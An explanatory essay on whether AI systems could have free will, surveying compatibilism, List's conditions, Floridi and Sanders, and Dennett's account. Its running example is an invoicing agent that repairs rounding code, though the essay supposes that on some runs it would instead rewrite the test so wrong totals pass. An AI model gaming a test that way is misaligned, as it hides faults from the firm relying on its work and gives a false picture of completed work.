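# Could AI Systems Have Free Will?

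## What free will means and how an AI agent works

Free will is an agent's capacity to choose among alternative actions and to control what it does. Philosophers since Plato and Aristotle have argued over what this capacity requires and whether human beings have it. The question of whether artificial systems could have it is much newer, and has become less unusual now that companies sell language-model agents. These programs connect a language model (a system trained to continue text) to memory, tools and a control loop so that it can pursue a task over many steps.

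Suppose a small firm asks such an agent to get an automatic test of its invoicing program to pass. The test fails because some totals are a cent too high. The agent could correct the rounding in the program or rewrite the test so that the wrong totals pass. It corrects the rounding and writes in the log that changing the test would only hide the fault.

Most people reading that log would say that the agent chose to repair the code. In a minimal sense it did, because the task allowed two outcomes and something inside the system determined which one occurred. A coin-sorting machine also chooses in this sense. The harder question is whether the agent chose in the sense that the firm's bookkeeper would have, so that the repair was up to it. Addressing that question requires some vocabulary from philosophy and a rough idea of what happens between the instruction and the repair.

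### Free will and determinism

Philosophers describe a free action as one that is "up to" the person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), they usually mean either that she was able to choose otherwise or that she is the source of the action. They disagree about whether free will needs both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) illustrates being the source with a person who picks up a cup of coffee. She produces that movement, whereas the beating of her heart merely happens to her.

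Courts rely on a similar contrast. *Can AI systems have free will* (List, 2025) compares a premeditated crime with harm that a sleepwalker causes by accident. Judges attribute the crime to the offender's free will, but they don't treat the sleepwalker's act as freely willed. For much the same reason, they treat a competent adult differently from someone who acts under compulsion or while intoxicated. List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, wants an account of free will that preserves these distinctions, and he bases his three conditions for free will in AI on them.

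Free will requires more than doing what one wants without obstruction, though Thomas Hobbes came close to defining freedom as only that in the seventeenth century. A person having full hallucinations may do exactly what she wants, unobstructed, but few would say that she acts of her own free will.

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of a system at one time, together with its laws or rules, fixes everything it does later. For example, once the pins on a music box's cylinder are in place and the spring is wound, every note is fixed. Philosophers usually ask whether determinism is true of the whole world, including people. For AI, it also matters whether determinism is true of a particular program, since a program could be deterministic even if the world as a whole is not.

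Determinism seems to threaten free will because it allows a person only one future given her past, while a voter in the booth appears to have more than one open to her. This differs from compulsion. If determinism is true, it applies both to a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint and to a man who gives to charity after a week's thought, but only the first is compelled.

Three views of this threat dominate the debate. Take a woman who reads a lease twice, sleeps on it and signs in the morning.

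- **Compatibilism** is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. For a compatibilist her signature can be free if it came from her own judgement in the right way, even if the state of the world the night before already settled it.
- **Libertarianism**, which has no link here to the political term, is the view that free will exists and requires that nothing beforehand settles some choices. With her reasons, her mood and every atom in the room just as they were, she could still have put the pen down.
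- **Free-will scepticism** is the view that nobody has free will, human or machine. As List reports the sceptics' position, what we call her free choice was no more under her control than a reflex.

Compatibilists and libertarians both believe in free will, and their views overlap. In a passage on the website Information Philosopher, the libertarian Robert Kane grants that many kinds of freedom worth wanting are compatible with determinism. He reserves the term "free will" for a further power, that of being "the ultimate creator and sustainer" of some of one's own ends. So Kane and a compatibilist could agree that nobody forced the woman, that she understood the lease and that she signed for reasons of her own, and still disagree about whether she signed of her own free will.

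Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, give the best available count of who holds what. For the 2020 PhilPapers Survey they wrote to 7,685 philosophers around the world who publish in English or teach in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed the questionnaire. On free will, the shares who accepted or leaned towards each answer were:

| View | Share of respondents |
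|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59.2% |
| Libertarianism | 18.8% |
| No free will | 11.2% |
| Other | 11.4% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one view. "Other" includes the 4.55% who described themselves as agnostic or undecided, according to the survey's results page, PhilPapers' *Free will*. Compatibilism also had a majority in the first survey, in 2009, and its share rose from 59.1% to 62.8% among comparable departments.

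The response rate was 23%, so respondents may differ from those who didn't respond, and about four in five placed themselves in the analytic tradition. The results therefore can't be taken as the views of philosophers in general. The question did not mention machines, but if the compatibilist majority is right, determinism alone does not rule out free will in a program. The program might still fail to meet other requirements, and compatibilists disagree about what those are, including whether the ability to do otherwise is one of them.

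### Moral agency, responsibility and sentience

Discussions of AI often confuse free will with three related ideas. Moral agency is the capacity to recognise moral considerations and act on them. Moral responsibility is being an appropriate target of praise or blame for what one does. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. It is one form of consciousness, which is having subjective experience of any kind.

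List gives great apes as an example of free will without moral agency. He thinks it plausible that they act on goals, choose between options and control what they do, but largely lack the capacity for moral thought. A chimpanzee that snatches fruit from a smaller one may well have chosen to, but blaming it would be a mistake. So on List's understanding of the terms, a being can also have free will without being morally responsible for what it does.

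The reverse case, moral agency without free will, depends more on one's philosophy. If the sceptics are right that nobody has free will, a clerk who refuses a bribe because he sees that taking it would be wrong has moral agency but no free will. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that the concept of a moral agent applies widely to things without free will or mental states, including artificial agents, though their concept is looser than the one defined above. List instead treats free will as a prerequisite for moral agency.

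Responsibility differs from moral agency because it applies to particular acts. Someone who can tell right from wrong is still not to blame for breaking a neighbour's window while sleepwalking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the kind of responsibility at stake in most of the free-will debate is accountability, which means that people deserve blame for doing wrong and praise for doing more than others could reasonably expect of them. Most philosophers think people deserve neither unless the act was up to them. A few, including Harry Frankfurt, have denied that responsibility requires free will.

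A being can be sentient without having free will. The clearest example is a newborn baby, who can be in pain long before she can weigh one course of action against another. In the PhilPapers Survey, 84.3% of respondents to a question about other minds thought that at least some newborns are conscious. List gives a more extreme, hypothetical example, an "experience machine" that has experiences but never chooses or controls anything.

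His example of free will without sentience is the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but has no experience. This example is shakier. Bourget and Chalmers found that only 24.4% of respondents thought zombies metaphysically possible, while 36.5% thought them conceivable but not possible and 16.4% thought them inconceivable. A conceivable zombie is arguably enough to show that "free" and "conscious" differ in meaning, but it would not show that anything in the actual world could have free will without consciousness.

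Only 3.4% of respondents thought that any AI system of the time was conscious, and 39.2% thought that some future system would be. They answered in autumn 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so the first figure is a poor guide to opinion about present systems. Both figures also measure opinion about consciousness rather than free will. A philosopher who is sure that the invoicing agent feels nothing could still think that it chose to repair the code, unless she thinks that choosing requires feeling.

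### How the agent arrives at an action

The language model inside the agent is, mechanically, a very large collection of numbers, its weights. The developer adjusts them during training, and they then stay fixed while the agent works. Text enters the model as tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, which is higher the better that token continues the text so far. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

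p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) ÷ the sum of exp(z(j) / T) over all tokens j

Here z(i) is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator can change. Nothing random has happened yet, so the same weights, text and temperature give the same probabilities.

Suppose the agent will fix the rounding if its next token is "code" and rewrite the test if it is "test". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.7 for "code" and 0.3 for "test", and every other token is too improbable to matter. Raising the temperature to 2 brings the two probabilities closer together, to about 0.60 and 0.40, while lowering it to 0.5 moves them further apart, to about 0.84 and 0.16. At a temperature of zero, by convention, the program takes the most probable token, so the agent repairs the code every time.

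At any higher temperature the program has to draw. It gets a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random number generator and outputs "code" if the number is below 0.7, "test" if it is 0.7 or above. The generator is ordinary arithmetic that starts from a number called the seed, and a toy version is simple enough to check by hand:

1. Multiply the seed by 5 and add 3.
2. Divide by 16 and keep only the remainder.
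3. Divide that remainder by 16 to get a number between 0 and 1.

Seed 1 gives 8, and 8/16 is 0.5, so the agent repairs the code. Seed 2 gives 13, and 13/16 is 0.8125, so it rewrites the test. Every run that starts from seed 1 gives 0.5 and ends in the repair.

Of the sixteen seeds from 0 to 15, twelve lead to "code" and four to "test", which roughly matches the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Real generators have many more possible states and match the probabilities far more closely. The outcome looks like chance to an onlooker who does not know the seed and can only guess, but someone who knows the seed can work it out in advance. The 0.3 describes how outcomes are spread across seeds. In the run that starts from seed 1, the arithmetic always leads to "code". Compatibilists and libertarians will probably disagree about whether such a spread gives the agent a real alternative.

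To produce an action, the control loop around the model adds each new token to the text and runs the model again until the output contains a command, such as an instruction to open a file or replace a line. The loop carries out the command, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This continues until the output signals that the task is finished or the loop reaches a limit. The weights do not change during this process, so information carries over from one step to the next only as text, including any notes that the agent saves to its memory and later reads back.

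Earlier words therefore change the probabilities of later ones. Once the agent has written that changing the test would only hide the fault, the probability of "code" at the point of choice might be 0.99 instead of 0.7. This makes it hard to say when the agent decided on the repair, if it decided on anything. The remark may have mostly settled the choice before the token "code" was drawn, and the remark itself came from a few dozen draws.

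To reproduce a whole run, an engineer must reuse the seed and keep the weights, the instruction and the temperature the same. The tools must also return the same results, and the hardware must do its sums in the same order. In commercial services that order often varies, because they process many customers' requests together on parallel chips. Adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding in the last digits. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the texts then diverge. Many services also use a fresh seed for each request. An engineer who repeats the invoicing job through such a service may well see the agent rewrite the test on the second try. If she keeps all of these things fixed, seed 1 produces the same repair again, including the remark about hiding the fault.

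## Why AI free will has been little discussed

Philosophers have written at length about whether AI systems could be moral agents or sentient, but List observes that very few have asked whether they could have free will. Someone who wonders about the invoicing agent will find much more to read on whether it feels anything, or who is to blame if the wrong totals reach a customer, than on whether the repair was up to the agent.

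### The evidence for neglect

List gives no publication count, so the claim rests on his own reading of the literature. In his introduction he names eight earlier works by other people as examples:

- Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, take free will to require special internal states that only humans, and perhaps superhuman beings, have.
- Krausová and Hazan (2013) and Sanchis (2018) tie free will to unpredictability, and List counts both works among the more negative verdicts.
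- Farnsworth (2017) thinks that present robots lack free will, mainly because they are not self-sustaining wholes in the way that organisms are.
- Blum and Blum (2022) deny that a deterministic machine in a deterministic world could have free will in the usual sense, though it could firmly believe that it did.
- Astobiza (2024) studies what the public believes, which is broadly that machines do not have free will.
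- Maier (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will*, finds it plausible that a sufficiently sophisticated AI system has free will.
- Martela (2025) argues that agents that run on language models already have it, in a functional sense.

That is a short list for a question that computer scientists raised long ago, though it is incomplete. List does not cite John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, who wrote about free will in robots in 2000. Half of the eight works date from 2022 or later, so the neglect may be ending.

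Others share List's impression. Maier wrote that people had discussed AI sentience more extensively and more precisely than AI free will. The physicist Sean Carroll (2026) said on his podcast episode *Christian List on Free Will and Levels of Reality* that people should think about such questions more than they do. Neither opinion is fully independent of List's, since Maier names List's theory of free will as one of two that could fit AI, and Carroll was introducing List as his guest. The PhilPapers Survey also supports List's impression, since it covered consciousness in AI systems but not free will in them.

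Counting titles would help test List's claim that AI free will has been little discussed, but it could make the subject look more neglected than it is. Some people who write about AI "autonomy", or about responsibility for what machines do, discuss choice and control without using the words "free will". List's claim is easiest to defend if it means that few people have used those words to ask the question.

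### Possible explanations

List tentatively suggests that many commentators ignored artificial free will because they thought of free will as distinctively human, but he offers no evidence. Maier offers a little evidence by finding the same bias in the way philosophers overlook animals. He attributes it to the ties between free will, theology and moral responsibility. He cites an argument by the philosopher Helen Steward against this bias. She argues that a dolphin can often reach the same place by several routes and settles which one it takes, unlike a rock rolling downhill. If people have free will, Steward sees no good reason to deny it to the dolphin.

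Maier adds that some well-known theories of free will rely on details of human psychology. In Harry Frankfurt's theory, for instance, free will depends on whether a person's will agrees with her desires about her own desires, and it is unclear whether an AI system has any such desires. Philosophers who work with a theory like that have little reason to consider machines.

People may also have written little about AI free will because they thought programs obviously lack it. Simon (2020), a student at McGill University, argued that robots cannot be moral agents because they lack free will and do only what someone programmed them to do. Maier replies that this description fits a pocket calculator, which can only give 8 for 4 + 4, much better than it fits AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system, whose neural networks learned their patterns in training. He thinks that if "programmed" is defined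 broadly enough to include AlphaZero, it probably includes the human brain too. The belief that programs are obviously unfree may not explain the lack of discussion, though, because many people also find it obvious that programs feel nothing, and AI consciousness is debated anyway.

Concern for the welfare of AI systems may partly explain why their sentience has been discussed more than their free will. If a system can suffer, people may have a duty to treat it decently, and it may be wrong for a company to delete it. Free will doesn't bear as directly on how people should treat a machine. This explanation is conjecture, and it doesn't explain why moral agency has also been widely debated, since that debate is mostly about what AI systems do to people.

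The state of the free-will debate may also put people off. Maier says it can look so muddled that asking about AI seems likely to make matters worse, and Carroll complains that people who argue about free will online do not always listen to each other. Both men discuss the question anyway. Their remarks are good evidence that the debate has a bad reputation, but they don't show how many authors it has deterred.

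The best-supported explanation is that people who wanted to discuss the ethics of AI found a way to do so without addressing free will. Floridi and Sanders were open about wanting to avoid the topic.

### Moral agency without free will

Floridi and Sanders argue that an artificial system can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. If they are right, we can ask whether a machine can do good or evil without asking whether it has free will. Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, say that this argument "catalyzed attention" to the moral status of computer systems that perform tasks for people. The citation database Scopus has counted 716 works that cite Floridi and Sanders, though a citation does not imply agreement.

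The argument starts from the idea that every description leaves something out. A level of abstraction, in their sense, is a chosen set of observables, meaning features that someone can check, each with a range of possible values. Floridi (2014), in *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, a later version of the argument, illustrates this with three people discussing what is probably a second-hand car. A possible buyer talks about its previous owner and anti-theft device, a mechanic about its engine and paint, and an economist about its running costs and market value. All three descriptions may be correct, but Floridi holds that one can still serve a given purpose better than another. For example, the mechanic's description is the most useful if the car will not start.

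Whether something is an agent also depends on the level at which one looks at it. At the chosen level, it must be interactive, meaning that it and its environment act on each other. It must be autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without an outside stimulus. And it must be adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it learns from experience. The autonomy condition is very weak, since even a lawn sprinkler on a timer meets it, though the sprinkler is not adaptable.

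Floridi illustrates the criteria with Menace, a noughts-and-crosses machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it may face, and each box holds coloured beads that stand for the available moves. An operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After a loss, she removes the beads she picked during the game. After a tie, she returns each one to its box with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more. After enough games, Menace stops losing. For example, if a box holds two red beads and two blue ones, the chance of picking red is 1/2. A win after picking red raises that chance to 5/7, and a loss lowers it to 1/3.

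Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to moves and make its own, but cannot see it learn. At that level it is not adaptable, and so not an agent. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, and at that level it meets all three criteria. Someone who can also look into the boxes finds that its rules never change and that a fixed procedure adjusts only the numbers of beads, so at that level Menace is not an agent.

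The same would probably be true of the invoicing agent. A bookkeeper who reads its log for several months may see it keep working between instructions and, because it saves notes, repeat fewer of its mistakes. An engineer with full access sees fixed weights and a file of notes that is fed to the model as text. By Floridi's reasoning, the program is an agent at the bookkeeper's level but not at the engineer's. He thinks the bookkeeper's level is the appropriate one for commercial software because its users cannot read the code.

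Floridi counts an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. He imagines two agents in a hospital, H and W, who both respond to a patient's condition, make their own decisions and learn from earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One agent is human and the other artificial, but an observer who sees only their actions cannot tell which is the human. Floridi concludes that an observer who calls the human a moral agent must also call the machine one.

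Whether an agent is good or evil then depends on whether its observables stay within a threshold, so we can judge it without considering its intentions. Suppose a pump learns from a patient's readings how much of a drug to give, and the limit is 10 milligrams an hour. The pump is good as long as it stays within that limit, and evil if it exceeds it even once.

Floridi briefly answers the objection that artificial agents are not free. He says they are free in the sense that they are non-deterministic and could have acted differently had they chosen differently. He is glad that this answer lets him avoid the debate about determinism. He takes the objection about responsibility more seriously and grants that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a machine. He therefore separates responsibility from "accountability", which he defines as being the source of the good or evil. Most writers on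 free will use "accountability" to mean deserving praise or blame, and Floridi says machines deserve neither.

The argument shows that people can sort machines into good and bad ones without a theory of free will, which may be all that someone testing drug pumps needs. But Floridi and Sanders use a very broad concept of a moral agent, which may include a dog that bites a child. Most people who ask whether AI could be a moral agent want to know whether it could recognise moral considerations and act on them. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, for example, connects moral agency with being accountable for one's behaviour. If accountability includes deserving blame, free will is relevant again.

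Blame also comes up among people who accept the levels of abstraction. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show differences between human moral agents and computers. It also raises the question of whether a system that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. If the designer is not responsible, people will want to know whether the system is, and they cannot determine that from a threshold on doses.

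List replies that Floridi and Sanders assumed too demanding a notion of free will. He agrees that AI systems are unlikely to have the special internal states that Floridi and Sanders had in mind, but denies that free will requires them. Their view is closer to his own notion of free will than they realised, since they already allow that artificial agents could have chosen and acted differently.

Floridi and Sanders's criteria for moral agency overlap with List's conditions for free will but don't include all of them. List also requires belief-like and goal-like states. Menace meets all three of Floridi and Sanders's criteria at the tournament level, yet its play can be explained without beliefs or goals. A system could therefore be a moral agent in their sense and still lack free will in List's.

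### Whether the question deserves more attention

The main reason to take up the question is responsibility. AI systems now make or help make decisions about diagnoses, investments and military targets, and when a decision goes wrong, people want to know whom to blame. List told Carroll that free will is necessary but not quite sufficient for responsibility. If so, finding that a system lacks free will might be more useful than finding that it has it. Showing that a diagnostic system lacks free will would rule out blaming it, and people could turn to the hospital and the developer. If the system did have free will, they would still have to find out whether it could understand moral norms and had the relevant information.

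Carroll gives another reason, calling free will in AI "a much easier question" than consciousness and maybe a more important one. In the interview, List says free will is easier to study because consciousness involves a first-person point of view, which science has trouble accommodating. An outside observer can use ordinary scientific methods to investigate whether a system represents its surroundings, chooses between options and acts on its goals. For instance, an engineer could change the invoicing agent's instruction from "make the test pass" to "make the totals correct" and see whether its behaviour changes to match. It is much less clear what experiment would show whether the agent felt anything.

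How much easier the question of free will is than the question of consciousness depends on what free will requires. Someone who thinks choice requires consciousness has to address consciousness first. A libertarian has to find out whether anything beforehand determined the choice. Carroll says he already agreed with List's way of thinking, so his comparison uses a definition of free will that outside observers can apply.

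Even that definition raises a difficulty that seldom arises with people. Carroll points out that a user can change a language model's personality with a single prompt, by telling it to be more impetuous or more conservative. List concedes that, if a system is that changeable, the meaningful units of agency may be very short-lived. It might then be unclear which agent chose the repair, and whether that agent still exists when a customer complains.

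Another response is to replace the general question with narrower ones. The firm could ask whether the remark in the log affected the repair, whether the agent would have rewritten the test under a tighter deadline, and who should pay if it had. People who will never agree about free will could agree on the answers to the first two. These are also easier to test than whether everything in the universe was bound to happen, because an engineer who controls the seed, the text and the hardware can rerun the agent.

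The narrower questions are probably enough for supervising and repairing AI agents, but they are less useful for assigning blame and credit. The firm may learn that the remark led to the repair and that a deadline would have prevented it, and still not know whether the agent deserves any credit. Deciding that requires a theory of free will to explain which of these facts matter and why. List partly follows the narrower approach, since he divides free will into three conditions that people can check separately. But he then claims that a system that meets all three has free will, which libertarians and sceptics reject.

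## Dennett's account of free will as a practical ability

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher at Tufts University, argued for decades that free will is a real ability in a world of ordinary physical causes. He thought that it evolved, as eyesight did, and that some creatures have more of it than others. If so, we can ask how much of it a machine has. List took from Dennett a method for telling whether something is an agent and the idea that free will should be something people have practical reasons to want.

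### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asks how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. He describes three strategies, which he calls stances.

Taking the physical stance means predicting what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. The player would have to trace the electrical signals from the keyboard through every circuit until the printer typed a reply. This would work in principle but be far too laborious, so people mostly use the physical stance when a machine breaks down. For example, a person can predict that an unplugged computer won't make a move without knowing anything about chess.

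Someone who takes the design stance ignores what a thing is made of and assumes that each part does its job. A player with a copy of the program could work out the machine's move by following the instructions by hand. People predict what an alarm clock will do in the same way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

A player who takes the intentional stance treats the machine as a rational opponent. She supposes that it has goals, such as checkmate, and information about the position, then works out the best move and expects the machine to make it. Her prediction may fail if the program has a weakness she doesn't know about. But Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so the intentional stance was the only practical way to predict their moves.

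The physical, design and intentional stances can all be correct at once, and which one to take depends on what someone is trying to do. A technician takes the physical stance towards the invoicing agent when replacing a faulty chip. An engineer takes the design stance when calculating its token probabilities, and a bookkeeper takes the intentional stance when expecting it to correct the rounding because it wants the totals to be right.

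Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, explains how to attribute beliefs and desires to a system. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and experience, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. Then we predict that it will act rationally on both. In one example, a woman hears on the telephone that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A physicist predicting this from particles alone would have to calculate every near miss on the road.

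In 1971 Dennett left open whether a chess computer really has beliefs, since he needed only that attributing beliefs to it predicts its moves. Ten years later he held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in many cases by attributing beliefs and desires to it is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". List quotes a 2009 version, in which anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. A lectern fails this test, because supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there predicts only that it will stay put, which we already knew.

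The criterion still includes many things, even clams and thermostats. Dennett accepts this, but he thinks a thermostat's "beliefs" are hardly about anything. If it were connected to a water tank instead of a boiler, it would regulate the water level just as well, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs it could do unchanged, and makes it more plausible that it has beliefs about the temperature of the room it heats.

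The invoicing agent is closer to the improved thermostat. If the firm gave it a stock list instead of invoices, it would read the new files and do something different, whereas the simple thermostat would carry on as before. This makes the agent a more serious candidate for having beliefs, though a system that passes Dennett's test, as a clam does, can still be a long way from free will.

### Whether the patterns are real

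One objection is that the intentional stance makes agency depend on the observer. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians so clever that they could predict every human movement from physics. They would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, just as an engineer does not need to attribute them to a thermostat. If having beliefs means being predictable from the intentional stance, we seem to have them only relative to observers as limited as ourselves.

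Dennett replies that observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. Suppose a Martian predicts the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes when dialing a number to order 500 shares. Countless other movements, by this broker or someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see what these movements have in common has missed something about the world, even if his physical predictions are accurate.

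Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a test for when such a pattern is real. He prints a frame of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the frame shows five black bars. Then he adds random errors. Sending the frame exactly, dot by dot, takes 900 bits. The frame contains a pattern if some shorter description would also reproduce it exactly, whether or not anyone has found that description.

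If nine dots are wrong, a list of the errors takes 90 bits, since ten bits are enough to pick out any one of 900 dots (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Even with a short statement of the rule added, that is far less than the 900 bits needed to send the whole frame. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, such a list would take 2,250 bits, which is more than sending the whole frame. But an efficient code needs only about 730 bits for the errors, so the bars are still a real pattern. Once each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, the pattern is gone, because no code based on the bars saves anything.

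Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. This rule determines the grid's whole future. Some groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid. Others, called eaters, destroy gliders and repair themselves. Mathematicians have shown that such parts could in principle form a computer able to run any program, including a chess program. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across.

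An observer who saw only cells would have to update trillions of them over many thousands of ticks to find out what this machine would do next. An observer who realised that it was playing chess could predict its behaviour by looking for White's best move. Her prediction might be wrong, because the program could play badly or stray debris could break the machine, but it would take far less computation. By Dennett's test the chess player is a real pattern, even though that world contains only cells that follow one rule.

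Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with astrology, which also offers a rich system of patterns. He says people have got rich by selling astrologers' patterns to others, but never by betting on them. The intentional stance has a record of successful bets. He thinks philosophers such as Richard Rorty, who hold that the pattern is only in the eyes of those who see it, cannot explain that difference.

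I think this is a good reply to the charge that anything goes, but it still leaves some role for the observer. Dennett grants that two people could interpret the same woman differently and each predict her behavior well for years, but disagree about whether she will take her own life. If neither has the better record overall, no deeper fact settles which interpretation describes her real beliefs.

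The same could happen with the invoicing agent. One bookkeeper may predict its behaviour by supposing that it wants correct totals, another by supposing that it wants to please the firm. Both would make the same predictions for most jobs. If they do equally well on the jobs where their predictions differ, Dennett has to say that there is no answer to what the agent really wanted. That matters little for getting the invoices done, but it matters a good deal if someone wants to praise or blame the agent for its motives. List treats the observer's success as evidence for something real in the system, rather than as the definition of agency.

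### Being caused and being controlled

In *Elbow Room: The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting* (1984), Dennett starts from what people fear when they worry about free will: being a puppet, a prisoner, or the victim of a hypnotist or of a surgeon who has wired their brain. In each case, somebody else is in charge. Dennett argues that determinism alone doesn't put anyone else in charge, so it takes away much less than people think.

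Dennett's argument depends on the difference between being caused and being controlled. In *Elbow Room*, A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A child controls a radio-controlled model aeroplane as long as she can make it climb, turn or land when she wants. If it flies out of range, she loses control of it, even though she built and launched it. Control requires wants, or something like them, and feedback about the thing being controlled. The past caused what we are doing now, but it does not control us, because it has no wants and receives no feedback that it could use to correct what we do.

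Spacecraft show how a machine could come to control itself. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so engineers on Earth cannot steer a probe around a boulder it is about to hit. They have to build it to detect the boulder, compare its options and correct its own course. Every step of its program may be deterministic, and its behaviour traces back to the people who designed it. But when the probe reaches a crater nobody knew about, it has the current information and makes the corrections. On Dennett's account, the probe is then controlling itself, even though the engineers no longer control it.

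By this standard, the invoicing agent controls itself less than the probe does, though its program is far more sophisticated. The firm can read the agent's log, stop it and give it new instructions at any point. If the agent always does as it is told, the firm can put it into almost any state the firm wants, which is what Dennett means by control. When the agent works alone overnight, it controls more of what happens. How much an AI system controls itself therefore depends partly on how people use it, so an engineer could not determine it from the weights alone.

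The freedom Dennett defends is therefore the familiar ability to notice what matters, weigh it, act on it and learn from the result. List defends this modest standard by pointing to the courts. Judges enforce contracts without asking whether the signer could have broken the laws of nature or had controlled everything that formed his character, and if they required either, no contract would bind anyone.

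### Avoiding harm in a deterministic world

In *Freedom Evolves* (2003) Dennett argues that determinism doesn't make everything inevitable, though even people who accept that the past doesn't control them may feel that it does. He takes "inevitable" literally, to mean unavoidable, so whether something is inevitable depends on whether anyone can avoid it. A deterministic world can contain agents that are good at avoiding things.

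*True Believers* opens with a story that helps to distinguish fate from determinism. A servant in Baghdad sees Death in the market and flees to Samarra, where Death has an appointment with him that evening. If fate rules, a man meets the same end whatever he does, but under determinism what happens to him usually depends on what he does. If a man sees a brick flying towards him, he ducks, and it misses him because he ducked. It would have hit a man who was looking the other way.

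For Dennett, avoiding a harm means acting on a warning so that what one had reason to expect doesn't happen. A person who ducks a brick therefore avoids it, even if he was always going to duck. One might object that the brick was then never going to hit him, so he avoided nothing. Dennett replies that nobody can change the actual future into a different one, whether or not determinism is true. People avoid harms constantly, and they would still do so if physicists proved that the world is deterministic.

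Dennett again uses the Game of Life. A glider can wreck a simple arrangement of cells in its path. A more elaborate arrangement could, in principle, detect the approaching glider and move aside. Both arrangements follow the same deterministic rule, but only the second could avoid a collision.

The ability to avoid harm comes in degrees. A clam can close its shell but do little else about danger. A mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another can choose its route, and a person can read a flood map before buying a house. Natural selection favours creatures that foresee harm and avoid it, and people also have language, which lets them warn each other of dangers none of them has met. List quotes Dennett's description of a human as about a hundred trillion cells, each a "mindless mechanism", with no extra ingredient. If mindless parts can form something that avoids harm on purpose,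 engineers may be able to build such a thing too.

With Christopher Taylor, Dennett also argued that, in one sense, a deterministic chess program could have made another move. The argument about avoidance doesn't depend on that claim, and it shows that determinism is compatible with foresight and skill. A libertarian can accept all of this and still object that the man's ducking was settled before he was born. Dennett replies that the man's situation lacks nothing of practical value, and at this point the two disagree about values at least as much as about facts.

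### Luther and the ability to do otherwise

Dennett's most controversial claim is that a free act needs no alternative. His example is Martin Luther, who refused to take back his criticism of the Roman Catholic Church and is supposed to have said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." In *Elbow Room*, Dennett accepts that Luther's conscience may really have made it impossible for him to recant. Even so, Luther wasn't trying to escape responsibility, and most people regard his refusal as a model of a free act.

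Dennett similarly says that nobody could get him to torture an innocent person by offering him a thousand dollars. He takes this inability as a sign that his judgement works, and he wouldn't want to be freer in that respect.

He adds that we are rarely interested in whether someone could have done otherwise in circumstances identical down to the last atom. Those circumstances will never recur, so nobody could find out. After an accident, we want to know whether the driver would do the same on another wet evening, and whether a warning or a fine would make a difference. An engineer can repeat a run of the invoicing agent exactly, but the firm would learn more from running the agent on a hundred similar faults.

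List reads Luther differently. On his view, Luther had the option of recanting but firmly rejected it because it would have meant abandoning his values. This reading fits the way people normally talk, since "I can't come to dinner tonight" often means that the speaker has decided to do something else. It also explains why Luther deserves admiration, because he could have saved himself a lot of trouble by giving in.

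List's reading of Luther seems better to me, since Luther presumably knew how to say the words. Dennett's torture example is harder for List, because some people may be so revolted by an act that they could not bring themselves to do it even if they tried. If their refusal is still free, some free acts need no alternative. List could reply that these people are free in a different way, for instance because they freely became the kind of person who refuses, but that reply weakens the requirement for alternatives, which he wants to keep.

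The choice between Dennett's and List's accounts matters when the agent is a machine. Suppose training has made the invoicing agent incapable of rewriting a test to hide a fault. On Dennett's view, the repair could still be free if the agent has the other abilities, while on List's view it would be free only if the agent could in some sense have rewritten the test.

The libertarian Robert Kane has complained that accounts without alternative possibilities are too "watered down" to count as free will. List partly sympathises. In Nautilus' *Yes, Determinists, There Is Free Will* (2019), he says he found Dennett's books very persuasive but began to notice "little gaps or instances of imprecision". He rejects the idea that endorsing one's action is enough for free will, and he agrees with sceptics that it requires a real choice.

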